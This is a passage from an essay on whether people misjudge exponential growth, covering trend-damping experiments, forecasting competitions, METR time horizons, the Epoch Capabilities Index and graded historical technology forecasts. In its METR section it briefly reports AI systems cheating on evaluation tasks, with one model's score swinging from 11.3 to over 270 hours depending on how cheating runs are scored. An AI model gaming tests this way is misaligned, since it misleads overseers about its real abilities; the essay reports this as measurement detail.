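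Jones thinks people extend a quadratic curve, as later work on graphs also suggests, and his best-fitting one gives $55. The Canadians were closer to a straight line, which gives about $19 if the last rise of $1.24 is repeated. The distance a dropped stone falls grows quadratically with time, so one could as easily argue that people evolved to expect quadratic curves as straight lines.

Israelis, who had recently lived through high inflation, also guessed too low on the same kind of question, but by much less. Their guesses were consistently above the quadratic curve, while the Canadians' had been below it. The two countries differ in many ways besides inflation, so this doesn't prove that experience made the difference. But it fits with how people handle kinds of growth they have met before, and with the gains from mathematical knowledge and better presentation. A hard-wired rule should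 change less with experience, knowledge and presentation.

People can also keep making a mistake for reasons that aren't genetic, such as poor feedback. Bhui and colleagues distinguish "kind" learning environments, where feedback is quick and clear, from "wicked" ones, where it is late, confusing or absent. Predicting long-range growth is near the wicked extreme. Someone who misjudges a technology's next ten years has to wait ten years to find out, and may have forgotten the prediction by then.

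There is good evidence that people commonly default to straight lines, at least if they have been to school. The idea that natural selection favoured this as a way of forecasting is a conjecture, and the claim about AI doesn't depend on it. Even if the conjecture is true, people aren't necessarily stuck with the habit. The Mundurucu way of spacing numbers is as likely to be inherited as anything described here, and a few years of school changed it. But it changed only for Portuguese numerals, not for the Mundurucu's own number words, so someone who has learned to handle compound interest may still not apply that skill to AI.

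## When it is sensible to expect a trend to slow

In most laboratory tasks, the correct answer is based on growth continuing, but most things that grow fast eventually slow down. A habit of guessing low could therefore cause errors in a test on number series and still serve people well in other situations.

### Judging a rule by where people use it

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has made the best-known case for judging mental habits this way. In his account, which he calls ecological rationality, a rule of thumb is good or bad only relative to the environment in which people use it. Researchers at the Center for Adaptive Behavior and Cognition, which he directed at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, test a rule by how accurately it predicts new data from real environments. Psychologists in an older tradition check whether people's judgements agree with logic and probability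 theory.

Simple rules often do well on Gigerenzer's test. He and two colleagues used 39 real data sets to compare linear regression with a rule that chooses between two options almost entirely on the single best clue. Regression fitted the original data better, but the one-clue rule was slightly better on new cases. (Simple rules also matched individual forecasters in a 2022 tournament that included questions about AI.)

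A formula from statistics explains how this can happen:

total prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias here is how far a method's predictions are off on average, and variance is how much they change depending on the data the forecaster happened to see. Suppose one forecaster is always 10 points too low, and another is right on average but misses by 20 points in either direction each time. Their average squared errors are 100 and 400, so the biased forecaster is much more accurate. Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton call the tendency to look at bias and ignore variance the "bias bias".

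Even if people always guess low, whether they should forecast differently depends on whether another method would do better on the same kind of trend.

### Why people flatten trends

Trend damping, or flattening, has at least three possible explanations, which Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, set out to separate:

- **Under-adjustment.** People start from the last value they saw and move too little in the direction of the trend.
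- **Context.** People pull each forecast towards the average of the trends they have met in the experiment.
- **Adaptation.** People have learned how fast things usually grow, and pull each forecast towards that.

In the first experiment, online volunteers played an adviser to a company. Each saw 20 graphs of 50 past sales figures and clicked where they thought the next eight would fall. The figures followed a formula, plus some random scatter:

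y = 50 + 300(x/50)^k

Here x is time and y is the height on the screen in pixels. Every curve reached 350 pixels at the fiftieth figure. The curve is a straight line if k is 1, speeds up if k is above 1, and slows down if k is below 1. Over the next eight periods, it climbs 104 pixels if k is 2, 48 if k is 1, and 9 if k is 0.2.

On steep curves, the 662 participants' forecasts fell below the true course, and the gap grew the further ahead they looked. On the flattest curves they forecast too much growth, which Harvey and Reimers call anti-damping. More scatter made both errors larger. Participants also gave higher forecasts for the same curve when the other curves they saw were steep.

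Under-adjustment can't produce anti-damping, because someone who starts at the last value and doesn't move far enough towards a rising trend line always ends up below it. We could add that people sometimes move too far, but without a rule for when they do, the explanation would fit any result.

The second experiment used straight lines and paid people for accuracy, in case the volunteers in the first had not tried hard. Some of the 243 participants saw lines with slopes from 0.6 to 3.8 pixels per period, and the rest saw steeper lines, from 3.0 to 6.2.

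| Slope shown | Set it belonged to | Average forecast slope, little scatter | Average forecast slope, much scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Gentle | 0.89 | 1.20 |
| 3.8 | Gentle | 3.34 | 3.15 |
| 3.8 | Steep | 3.68 | 3.90 |
| 6.2 | Steep | 5.42 | 4.89 |

People's forecasts varied widely, but they tended to double the gentlest slope and reduce the steepest by a fifth. Their forecasts for the line with a slope of 3.8 depended on which other lines they saw with it.

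This is a sensible way to handle uncertain data. If scatter hides the true slope, the best estimate is a weighted average of the slope in the data and the typical slope, with more weight on the typical slope when the data are worse. But this doesn't rule out the context explanation, and if context alone explained damping, damping would be a product of how psychologists design experiments.

In the third experiment, more than 1,200 people each saw only one series, so other trends could not influence their forecasts. They still damped straight lines and accelerating curves, and their forecasts for decelerating curves were too high. Harvey and Reimers conclude that people already have expectations about how things grow. The instructions said that the series was based on real business trends, so participants had good reason to use what they knew about business.

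The anti-damping in this experiment is fragile, though. It is statistically significant when Harvey and Reimers exclude everyone with an outlying forecast, but disappears when they include all the participants. The damping appears either way. Only the anti-damping rules out a combination of the other two explanations, in which people under-adjust when they see one series and also drift towards the average when they see many.

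Some findings also don't fit well with the idea that people damp trends because experience has taught them to. People in the third experiment gave higher forecasts when the graph showed profits than when it showed losses, which may be optimism. Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Anchoring Model*, showed 1,620 people four years of monthly salaries and asked for the next month's. Those who clicked through the months one at a time forecast better than those who saw the whole series at once, apparently because they started from the latest salary while the others started from something nearer the average. Both groups saw the same salaries, so part of the error comes from how people take in the data.

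### Why flattening a trend often works

Harvey and Reimers give a reason why damping should pay. Growth needs resources, and in the end it outruns them. The standard description is logistic growth, which produces an S-shaped curve:

growth per period = r × x × (1 − x/K)

x is the present size, r is the initial growth rate and K is the limit. While x is tiny compared with K, the last bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As x approaches K, the bracket shrinks to zero, and so does growth. Researchers have fitted S-shaped curves to animal populations, tumours, the spread of new words and technologies, and donations after disasters. People familiar with such cases have good reason to expect fast growth to slow.

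Forecasting competitions offer a direct test, because the organisers hold back the latest part of thousands of real series and score each method on it. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tried out a damped method on the 1,001 series of the first competition, which the Greek statistician Spyros Makridakis ran. Their method forecasts a value m periods ahead as

S + T × (φ + φ² + … + φ^m)

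where S is the current level, T is the latest trend and φ is a damping factor that a computer fits to the data. If φ is 1, this is a straight line. With S at 100, T at 10 and φ at 0.9, the forecast rises by 9, then by 8.1, and so on. It reaches 179 after 20 periods, when a straight line would have reached 300, and never passes 190.

| Periods ahead | Average error, straight line | Average error, damped trend |
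|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 19.7% | 17.9% |
| 12 | 19.9% | 16.7% |
| 18 | 24.8% | 21.7% |

Damping the trend made little difference to forecasts one period ahead, but it cut the average error by about an eighth 18 periods ahead. The median error over all horizons hardly changed (8.4% against 8.8%), so the gain came mostly from avoiding very large errors.

The third competition, with 3,003 series, confirmed the gain at longer horizons. Gardner and McKenzie (2010), in *Why the damped trend works*, had a computer choose φ for each of those series, and it damped the trend in 84% of them, or 70% with a different way of setting the starting values. The most accurate method in that competition amounts to fitting a straight line and using half its slope. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, put "dampen trends/growth rates" first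 among five principles drawn from earlier research and from the fourth competition, which had 100,000 series. People who flatten a trend when they extend it are therefore doing roughly what a good statistical program does.

The table uses a straight line for comparison, whereas people's intuitive forecasts are said to fall short of an exponential curve. Gardner and McKenzie's method can produce exponential forecasts if φ is above 1, but they call that "probably a dangerous option" for automatic use. Later work damped the growth rate, so a quantity that has been doubling each period would be forecast to grow by a factor of 2^φ in the next period, 2^(φ²) in the one after, and so on. *Exponential smoothing with a damped multiplicative trend* reports encouraging results from this approach on the monthly series of the third competition.

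Even with damping of that kind, something that now doubles every period would grow 512-fold before levelling off if φ were 0.9. The competitions therefore give much more support for expecting exponential growth to slow than for expecting it to stop almost at once.

### A sensible forecast that misses low

Suppose a new service grew tenfold last year, from one million users to ten million. A careful forecaster looks at similar services and judges it equally likely to grow tenfold again or only 1.6-fold. She forecasts fourfold growth, to 40 million.

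Her forecast is 2.5 times too low if the trend holds and the service ends the year with 100 million users, and 2.5 times too high if the trend falters and it ends with 16 million. Forecasting fourfold growth makes the two possible misses equal because 4 is the square root of 10 × 1.6. A forecast of tenfold growth would have been exactly right half the time and more than six times too high the other half. A forecaster who cares about errors in numbers of users rather than ratios would choose the ordinary average, 5.8, which is also too low if the trend holds.

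In a year when the trend held, the forecaster's single number underestimated exponential growth, even though she took the possibility of tenfold growth seriously and gave it the right odds. So a single low miss doesn't show bias. If she published the odds along with the number, a critic could check whether they were reasonable.

Some low guesses in the laboratory look more reasonable if people expected growth to slow. In the series that ran 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, the correct answer five years later was about 22,000. A person who expected growth to ease from 2.7-fold a year to an average of 1.7-fold would answer about 2,200, a tenth of the correct answer. But two-thirds of the participants in the 1975 study guessed even lower. On the fitted formula, a person who takes in a fifth of the growth rate expects growth of only about 1.2-fold a year and answers about 400. Only a very abrupt slowdown would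 justify that answer, and nothing in the task suggested one.

### When growth persists

Damping suits ordinary trends but fails on unusual ones. One commercial system in the first competition damped every series, regardless of the data. It had some of the best median errors, but a few of its forecasts were extremely wrong, and Gardner and McKenzie found that its forecasts were well below the actual values for series with a strong trend. Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, recommends damping as the benchmark for all other methods but acknowledges that it may forecast too low when a series is trending strongly.

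The evidence for damping also comes from particular kinds of data. According to the International Institute of Forecasters, the 3,003 series in the third competition are mostly company, industry, macroeconomic, financial and population figures. These rarely multiply tenfold in a year. Forecasts for the yearly series reached only six years ahead. In a smaller sample from the first competition, most of the yearly series had a strong trend, and Gardner and McKenzie's program damped only about a fifth of them and did no better than a straight line. A technology that has doubled every year for decades would be unusual in either collection, and experience with shop prices and company sales would be a poor guide to its growth.

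Harvey and Reimers leave open whether people keep separate expectations for separate subjects. If people have only one general sense of how fast things grow, they will apply it to a virus or a computer chip as readily as to a sales chart. Experience does shift that sense, as it seems to have done for the Israelis who had lived through high inflation, but people must have the experience first. Harvey and Reimers show that people damp in a sensible direction, but they did not measure whether people damp by the right amount.

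Errors in one direction may also do more harm than errors in the other. *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19* (2020), by forecasters who began predicting the pandemic in early February 2020, argues that underestimating the spread and doing too little is much worse than spending too much on precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. The International Institute of Forecasters' *IJF special section* (2020) describes a follow-up exercise that used a model with a multiplicative trend and also stressed this asymmetry.

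When one mistake would do more harm than the other, people should take that into account in what they do, but it needn't change what they expect. Suppose that preparing for a boom that never comes does 1 unit of harm, and being unprepared for one that does come does 9. Preparing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a boom is above 1/(1 + 9), or 1 in 10. The forecaster with even odds should prepare, but she needn't raise her forecast above fourfold. Overestimating can also be the more harmful mistake. Gardner developed his method while working for the US Navy, which had excess stock because its forecasts of demand for spare parts were too high. When he tried a straight-line trend there, it consistently overestimated demand.

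### How to tell which kind of trend it is

One clue to whether a trend will slow is how steady it has been. Gardner interprets the damping factor φ as a measure of how long trends last, with an average of φ/(1 − φ) periods before a trend changes. When φ is 0.5, the average is one period, and he thinks it would be foolish to extrapolate at all. When φ is 0.9, it is nine periods. A growth rate that has barely moved in nine years deserves more trust than one that has fluctuated for nine months, although even the steady one may be near its end.

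A falling growth rate is another clue, but it appears late. In logistic growth, the rate drops in proportion to how much of the limit the quantity has used up. A quantity that starts out doubling every year takes about three and a half years to go from 1% of its limit to 10%, while its growth rate falls by only a tenth or so. Ordinary scatter in the data could easily hide that drop, yet at 10% the quantity is only a little over three doublings from its limit.

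The early part of a growth curve therefore isn't enough to tell when the trend will slow, and people have to ask what the growth depends on. Bartlett's bacteria grow in a bottle, and anyone who can see the bottle knows roughly when they must stop multiplying. For a new product, the limit might be the number of people who could want one. If no one can name a limit that the trend would reach within the forecast period, and whatever feeds the growth is itself still expanding, heavy damping needs some other justification. For AI, this means looking at computing power, money and data as well as test scores.

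The forecaster's own misses are also evidence about whether the trend will last. Suppose she thinks the trend is equally likely to be persistent, with a 90% chance of continuing each year, or ordinary, with a 10% chance. Together these give the even odds she started with, and so her forecast of fourfold growth. If the service then grows tenfold, the chance that the trend is persistent rises to 90%, and by the same method as before she should now forecast about 7.2-fold growth. After another tenfold year she should forecast about 8.2-fold. If growth stays tenfold throughout, her three forecasts are too low by factors of 2.5, 1.4 and 1.2. A forecaster who still says fourfold in the third year has ignored the growth in the first two, and can fairly be called biased.

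## Whether AI progress is the kind of growth people misjudge

The third premise, that AI progress is the kind of growth people misjudge, is true of some measures of progress and false of others. Some measures multiply every few months, while others rise by about the same amount each year. Scores on any one test must eventually flatten because they can't exceed 100%.

### Computing power and money

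The inputs to AI have grown exponentially. O'Neill and colleagues find that the computing power used to train leading systems doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024. Globaia's dashboard of Epoch AI data shows fivefold growth a year, about the same pace. Investment has also grown faster than the number of transistors on a chip, which doubles about every two years under Moore's law.

But exponential growth in inputs can produce linear growth in results. If every doubling of computing power added five points to some score, exponential growth in computing power would raise the score in a straight line. Testing the premise therefore requires a measure of what AI systems can do.

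### How METR measures task length

The measure that writers on AI cite most is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it because nobody could say what a rising benchmark score meant in practice. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the method formally:

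1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that marks the result. The version in use until May 2026 had 228 tasks.
2. Skilled people try each task against the clock, typically about four times in all. The geometric mean of the successful times is the task's length. For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid timings and used an expert's figure.
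3. An AI system gets the same instructions and tries each task several times. Reviewers check for runs in which it cheated.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the task's length in minutes, t:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which p is one half, which is 2^(α/β) minutes.

Suppose α is 7 and β is 1. The horizon is then 128 minutes, and the system has a 73% chance of success on tasks half that long and a 27% chance on tasks twice that long. Real systems are patchier than this curve. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

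Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and thought the trend might have sped up since 2024. Results from later models support this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the plot showed a doubling time of four months before its latest update. METR published that update in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

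METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises even faster. Nguyen and Fithian point out that a system's release date plays no part in estimating its horizon, so the steady doubling isn't built into the method. They improve on METR's estimates and don't challenge the exponential growth.

The growth rate is also more reliable than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It remains untested whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and make the growth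 rate wrong too.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes, so some of the growth just after GPT-4 came easily.

The old task set had too few long tasks, and METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. For a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports 11.3 hours if those runs count as failures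 and more than 270 if they count as successes. The November update added much longer tasks.

### An S-shaped curve through the same data

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) is the preprint that the Foundation for American Innovation used as its example of "exponential blindness". It fits an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had argued that any turning point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues estimated that it had already happened, on 6 June 2025.

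Ge and colleagues' S-curve fitted better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But they measured the error in the horizons themselves, while METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. A curve that gives 160 minutes for a model that scored 140 adds 400 to the total of squared errors, while one that gives 4 minutes for a model that scored 1 adds only 9, despite being wrong by a factor of four. Their measure therefore depends mostly on how close a curve passes to the last few models, and the S-curve has an extra parameter that helps it pass close to them. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and say they meant to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are.

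An S-shaped curve of this kind is at half its limit at its turning point. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes in April 2025 and that of GPT-5 at 137 minutes in August, so the horizon in June was roughly two hours and the curve's limit was roughly four hours. Here is how that limit compares with doubling o3's horizon and with what METR found.

| Way of forecasting | Time horizon in November 2026 |
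|---|---|
| S-shaped curve with its turning point in June 2025 | about 4 hours at most |
| Doubling every seven months from o3 | about 12 hours |
| Doubling every four months from o3 | about 49 hours |
| METR's finding | about 40 hours |

METR's exponential has been much closer, although the seven-month version was more than three times too low. METR changed its tasks, so these numbers aren't exactly comparable. But even if the latest horizon were too high by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the corrected figure would still be about 17 hours, four times the S-curve's limit.

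Ge and colleagues also had a second model, which held up longer. It treats a system's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic model and one for reasoning, the technique of training a system to work through a problem step by step before it answers. They put the turning point at November 2024 for the basic model and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levelled off. The November results are the first real test of this forecast, and they show no levelling off.

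This is weaker evidence against the idea behind the second model than against its forecast. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of S-curves can look exponential for a long time and still flatten once the last one passes its turning point. On their account, growth ends unless someone makes another breakthrough as big as reasoning. A defender could say that someone already has, and may be right. But unless people agree in advance on what counts as a breakthrough, no amount of further growth could be evidence against the model.

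### A trend or a law

Kurzweil also accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but he argues that new technologies keep replacing old ones and together produce endless exponential growth. *Making AI Inevitable* objects that he turns an observation about computer chips into a law of the universe, which he traces back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang.

People were extrapolating exponential growth in technology before computers existed. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and announced a "Law of Acceleration" for technology, which he later extended to human thought. He predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

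This criticism seems right about Kurzweil and Adams, but it doesn't apply to METR's plot. METR timed people on most of its tasks, checked how often AI systems completed the same tasks, and published data that its critics could reanalyse. It proposes no law to explain the growth, and it prefers an exponential to an S-curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. It adds that small changes in the data can greatly change the limit of an S-curve fitted to only the early part of the growth.

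The record covers only about seven years, though, and no measured trend is guaranteed to continue. *Making AI Inevitable* places the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the more cautious believers in transformative AI. He treats the continuation of current trends as likely but not certain, which is about as strong a claim as METR's data can support.

### Scores that stop at 100%

Most news about AI progress is about benchmark scores, which can't grow exponentially for long. Suppose the top score on a new benchmark is 2%, so the odds of a right answer are 2 to 98, and those odds double every quarter. After eight quarters the odds are 512 to 98, and the score is about 84%.

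| Quarter | Actual score | Straight line from quarters 0 and 1 | Constant multiple from quarters 0 and 1 | Straight line from quarters 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 6% | 8% | – |
| 4 | 25% | 10% | 30% | – |
| 6 | 57% | 14% | 114% | – |
| 8 | 84% | 17% | 437% | 91% |
| 10 | 95% | 21% | 1,680% | 125% |

Suppose a benchmark score starts at 2% and the odds of a correct answer double every quarter. The next score is 3.9%, and someone who draws a straight line through the two expects 17% after eight quarters, when the actual score would be 84%. This looks like exponential growth bias. But someone who notices that the score is nearly doubling, and keeps doubling it, will soon predict scores above 100%. Someone who starts watching just after the score passes 50% and draws a straight line will also expect too much, and may then conclude that AI has hit a wall when the score rises only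 from 91% to 95% in a quarter, even though the odds are still doubling.

So the same habit of extending a trend in a straight line makes people underestimate future gains on a new benchmark and overestimate them on an old one. Readers probably see more of the new ones, because researchers replace a test once it stops distinguishing the best models and choose new tests on which current models score poorly. News coverage then moves to scores near the bottom of a curve, where straight-line forecasts are too low.

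### The same progress as a straight line

On the right scale, a person can forecast the invented benchmark without knowing anything about exponentials. The logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount, about 0.69, every quarter, so extending the plotted line with a ruler gives a perfect forecast.

The Epoch Capabilities Index works in much the same way. It combines more than fifty benchmarks into one number for each model, using the formula

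score = σ(a × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer can find the values of C, D and a that best fit the scores of many models on many benchmarks. The index is C, and its units are arbitrary. When Epoch changed how it set the scale, GPT-5's index value went from 2.7 to 150.

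On this scale, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 that month. A forecaster who added 14 points a year to that score would have predicted about 167 for November 2026. The top score by then was 174, so the linear forecast was slightly too low, by roughly six months of progress.

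A straight line drawn earlier would have predicted less accurately. Epoch AI found that the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, a change that nobody could have predicted from the earlier points. People tend to underweight this kind of acceleration even when they read the existing trend correctly.

The same models can improve linearly on one measure and exponentially on another. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the index and the time horizon show essentially the same progress on two different scales. He found that the share of METR's tasks a model solves rises almost linearly with the logarithm of its time horizon, by about 6 percentage points per doubling. Three doublings a year would multiply the horizon by eight and raise the share of tasks solved by about 18 points. Someone who had followed that share could have forecast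 it by extending a straight line.

Lewis thinks that neither axis measures capability. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 293 minutes, and gave Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability, those two and a half months would have brought more progress than the whole history of computing before them. He suspects that much of the exponential trend comes from people, because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. That time also depends on who does the task. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired to do the same jobs on its code.

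He also doubts that the index and the horizon independently confirm an acceleration in 2024. Around then, researchers started writing many more tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and those tests separate reasoning models more sharply. Both measures could have risen faster partly because the tests changed. WeirdML, a single benchmark that Epoch used as a check, showed no acceleration.

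Lewis's objection is a good one against saying that AI is "a thousand times as capable" after ten doublings. It is weaker against using the time horizon to measure work. An employer who pays by the hour cares whether a system can do an hour's job or a week's, whatever that implies about its intelligence. By that measure the growth is exponential, and someone who extends last year's gain in a straight line will underestimate it.

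But METR's trend is based on software tasks. METR (2026) found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen. It has also found similar exponential trends in other fields, so some of them may just be running behind software. At a doubling every four months, a horizon a hundred times shorter would reach software's current level in a little over two years. Work that a program can't mark is harder still for AI. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI for the November update, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

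Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the 80% time horizons implied by models' scores on the Epoch index with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that the benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times too long, which would be a gap of about five doublings, or a year and a half at the recent pace. The gap would matter more if the real-work horizon were also growing more slowly than the benchmark-based one, and Naam says that OpenAI's grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implies. But on METR's trend the horizon would have doubled only about once in those four months, so the slow growth could easily be chance.

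## How forecasts of earlier technologies turned out

AI has been progressing rapidly for only a short time, but researchers have graded forecasts of other technologies from as far back as 1890. If people generally underrate technological change, most of those forecasts should have fallen short of what happened. Outside computing, forecasters' usual mistake was to predict too much progress. The clearest case of experts predicting too little is energy costs.

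### Why famous blunders mislead

People remember Ken Olsen, who co-founded the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, for doubting that anyone needed a computer at home. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* cites him as an example of experts underrating computers, but acknowledges that technology forecasts are usually far too optimistic. An equally good example of excessive optimism comes from 1966, when the American company TRW consulted 27 leading scientists and predicted a nuclear power plant on the moon in 1980 and robot soldiers doing most of the fighting by 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Megamistakes* (1989).

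The forecasts people retell are the ones that were wildly wrong, because those make good stories. Some were far too high and others far too low, so a writer can use them to argue that people overestimate change or that they underestimate it. strategy+business' *Why Don't We Anticipate Hockey Sticks* says that experts "massively underestimate" the growth of new technologies, while Influencer Relations' *No Alternative To Megamistakes?* says humanity has a "systematic bias toward overestimating the pace of change".

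Olsen was not typical even of his own industry. In 1962 John Mauchly, a computer pioneer, predicted that businessmen would carry personal computers in their pockets by the 1980s, and many others were as optimistic. Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor who wrote a book about failed forecasts, thought computing was the only industry where such optimistic predictions consistently came true. *Quote dump for Megamistakes* reproduces the passage.

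### Grading whole lists

A fairer method is to check every forecast in a document. Later researchers could do this with *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed a hundred innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century.

Richard Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each of a hundred forecasts on a five-point scale of "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?". About 45 had an average rating of 2 ("Okay") or better, which counted as a pass. Andy Hines, who teaches forecasting at the University of Houston, later graded the same list and counted 49 as correct and another 25 as close.

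Kahn and Wiener said they agreed with 90% to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers whether they meant something weaker, and points to a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations on which they would have bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. Those odds imply chances of between 17% and 83%, so Kahn and Wiener must have thought the hundred innovations on the first list were more than 83% likely. Fewer than half of those hundred arrived.

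Accuracy varied widely between fields. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with under about 50% in each of the other eight fields, which included transport, health, materials and aerospace. The judges gave their highest ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to the home and lasers. They gave their lowest to those of short- and long-term human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining, and cheap missile defence.

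The economist John Kay thinks Kahn and Wiener went wrong by extending trends. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), he says that anyone who in 1966 projected the historic pace of progress in materials, transport and drugs would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the only field where they would have expected too little. In the other three fields, people who assumed the recent pace would last were too optimistic, which is the reverse of what Kurzweil describes.

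Older forecasts did about as badly. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions that Americans made over those fifty years and found that under half had come true or were on the way. He also found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions of change and predictions that things would stay as they were. If people underrate change, the predictions of no change should have failed more often.

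Schnaars's own tally, in *Megamistakes* (1989), is the harshest. He reviewed dozens of studies, including TRW's, Kahn and Wiener's and forecasts from business magazines, and judged only about 20% accurate, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts*. His sample leans towards growth markets, where forecasters were often excited about a product.

### How the grading rule changes the score

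Kott and Perconti (2018) found a much better result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts, with four to ten grading each one, and the average score was 76%.

Kott and Perconti scored forecasts generously. They counted one as entirely true if, by 2020, any advanced country had a tested prototype of the system, sold it, or used it even experimentally. They didn't require wide use because armies often don't buy a weapon until they need it. This rule is reasonable for their purpose, but it leaves out adoption, where many other forecasts failed.

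Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a much stricter rule. A forecast counted as right only if it missed the year of the event by no more than 30% of the time it looked ahead. Forecasts up to ten years ahead were right 38% or 39% of the time, and longer ones 14%.

If someone in 1996 had predicted a guided shell for 2020 and an army had one working in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success. Under the stricter rule, the shell had to arrive within about seven years of 2020, so the forecast would fail because the forecaster expected progress to be too slow. Kott and Perconti's rule therefore gives a serious underestimate a perfect score. Albright's panel had the same problem, since something Kahn and Wiener expected by 2000 might have been ordinary by 1980.

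Lists of forecasts also miss some evidence of underrated change, because a listed invention that never came counts as overoptimism, while one that came without being listed doesn't affect the score. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their study and of the whole literature. Schnaars himself dismissed videotex, an early service for banking and looking things up on a screen, because most consumers had "no strong desire to manipulate checking accounts electronically", but the World Wide Web spread within a few years of his book.

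Most of these studies are better at detecting forecasts that predicted too much change than forecasts that predicted too little. The rule Fye and colleagues used can detect both, and they found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate how long something would take as to underestimate it. That is the most direct evidence against a general bias towards expecting slow change. Their comparison may have to leave out predicted events that never happened. If it does, the full record would show that forecasters tended to expect too much change.

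Muehlhauser's employer, then called Open Philanthropy, looked for better evidence, but its report *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* concludes that it is hard to learn much from past long-range forecasts, partly because so many are too vague to grade. The exact percentages deserve little trust, but in three studies with different graders and rules, forecasts about computers, information or robotics did better than the rest. In Kott and Perconti's data they scored 87%, compared with 65% for weapons, armour and vehicles. The gap is statistically significant whether or not a half-right forecast counts as a success (P = 0.004 if it does, 0.035 if it doesn't).

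### Promising too much

Experts are often more optimistic about a technology than other people. In *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, Tichy (2002) studied a German Delphi survey from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998. In a Delphi survey, experts answer questions anonymously, then answer them again after seeing the group's answers. The more people said they knew about a topic, the more optimistic they were, and top experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or government. Tichy attributes this optimism to the experts' involvement in the work and their neglect of the problems of building a technology and getting people to use it.

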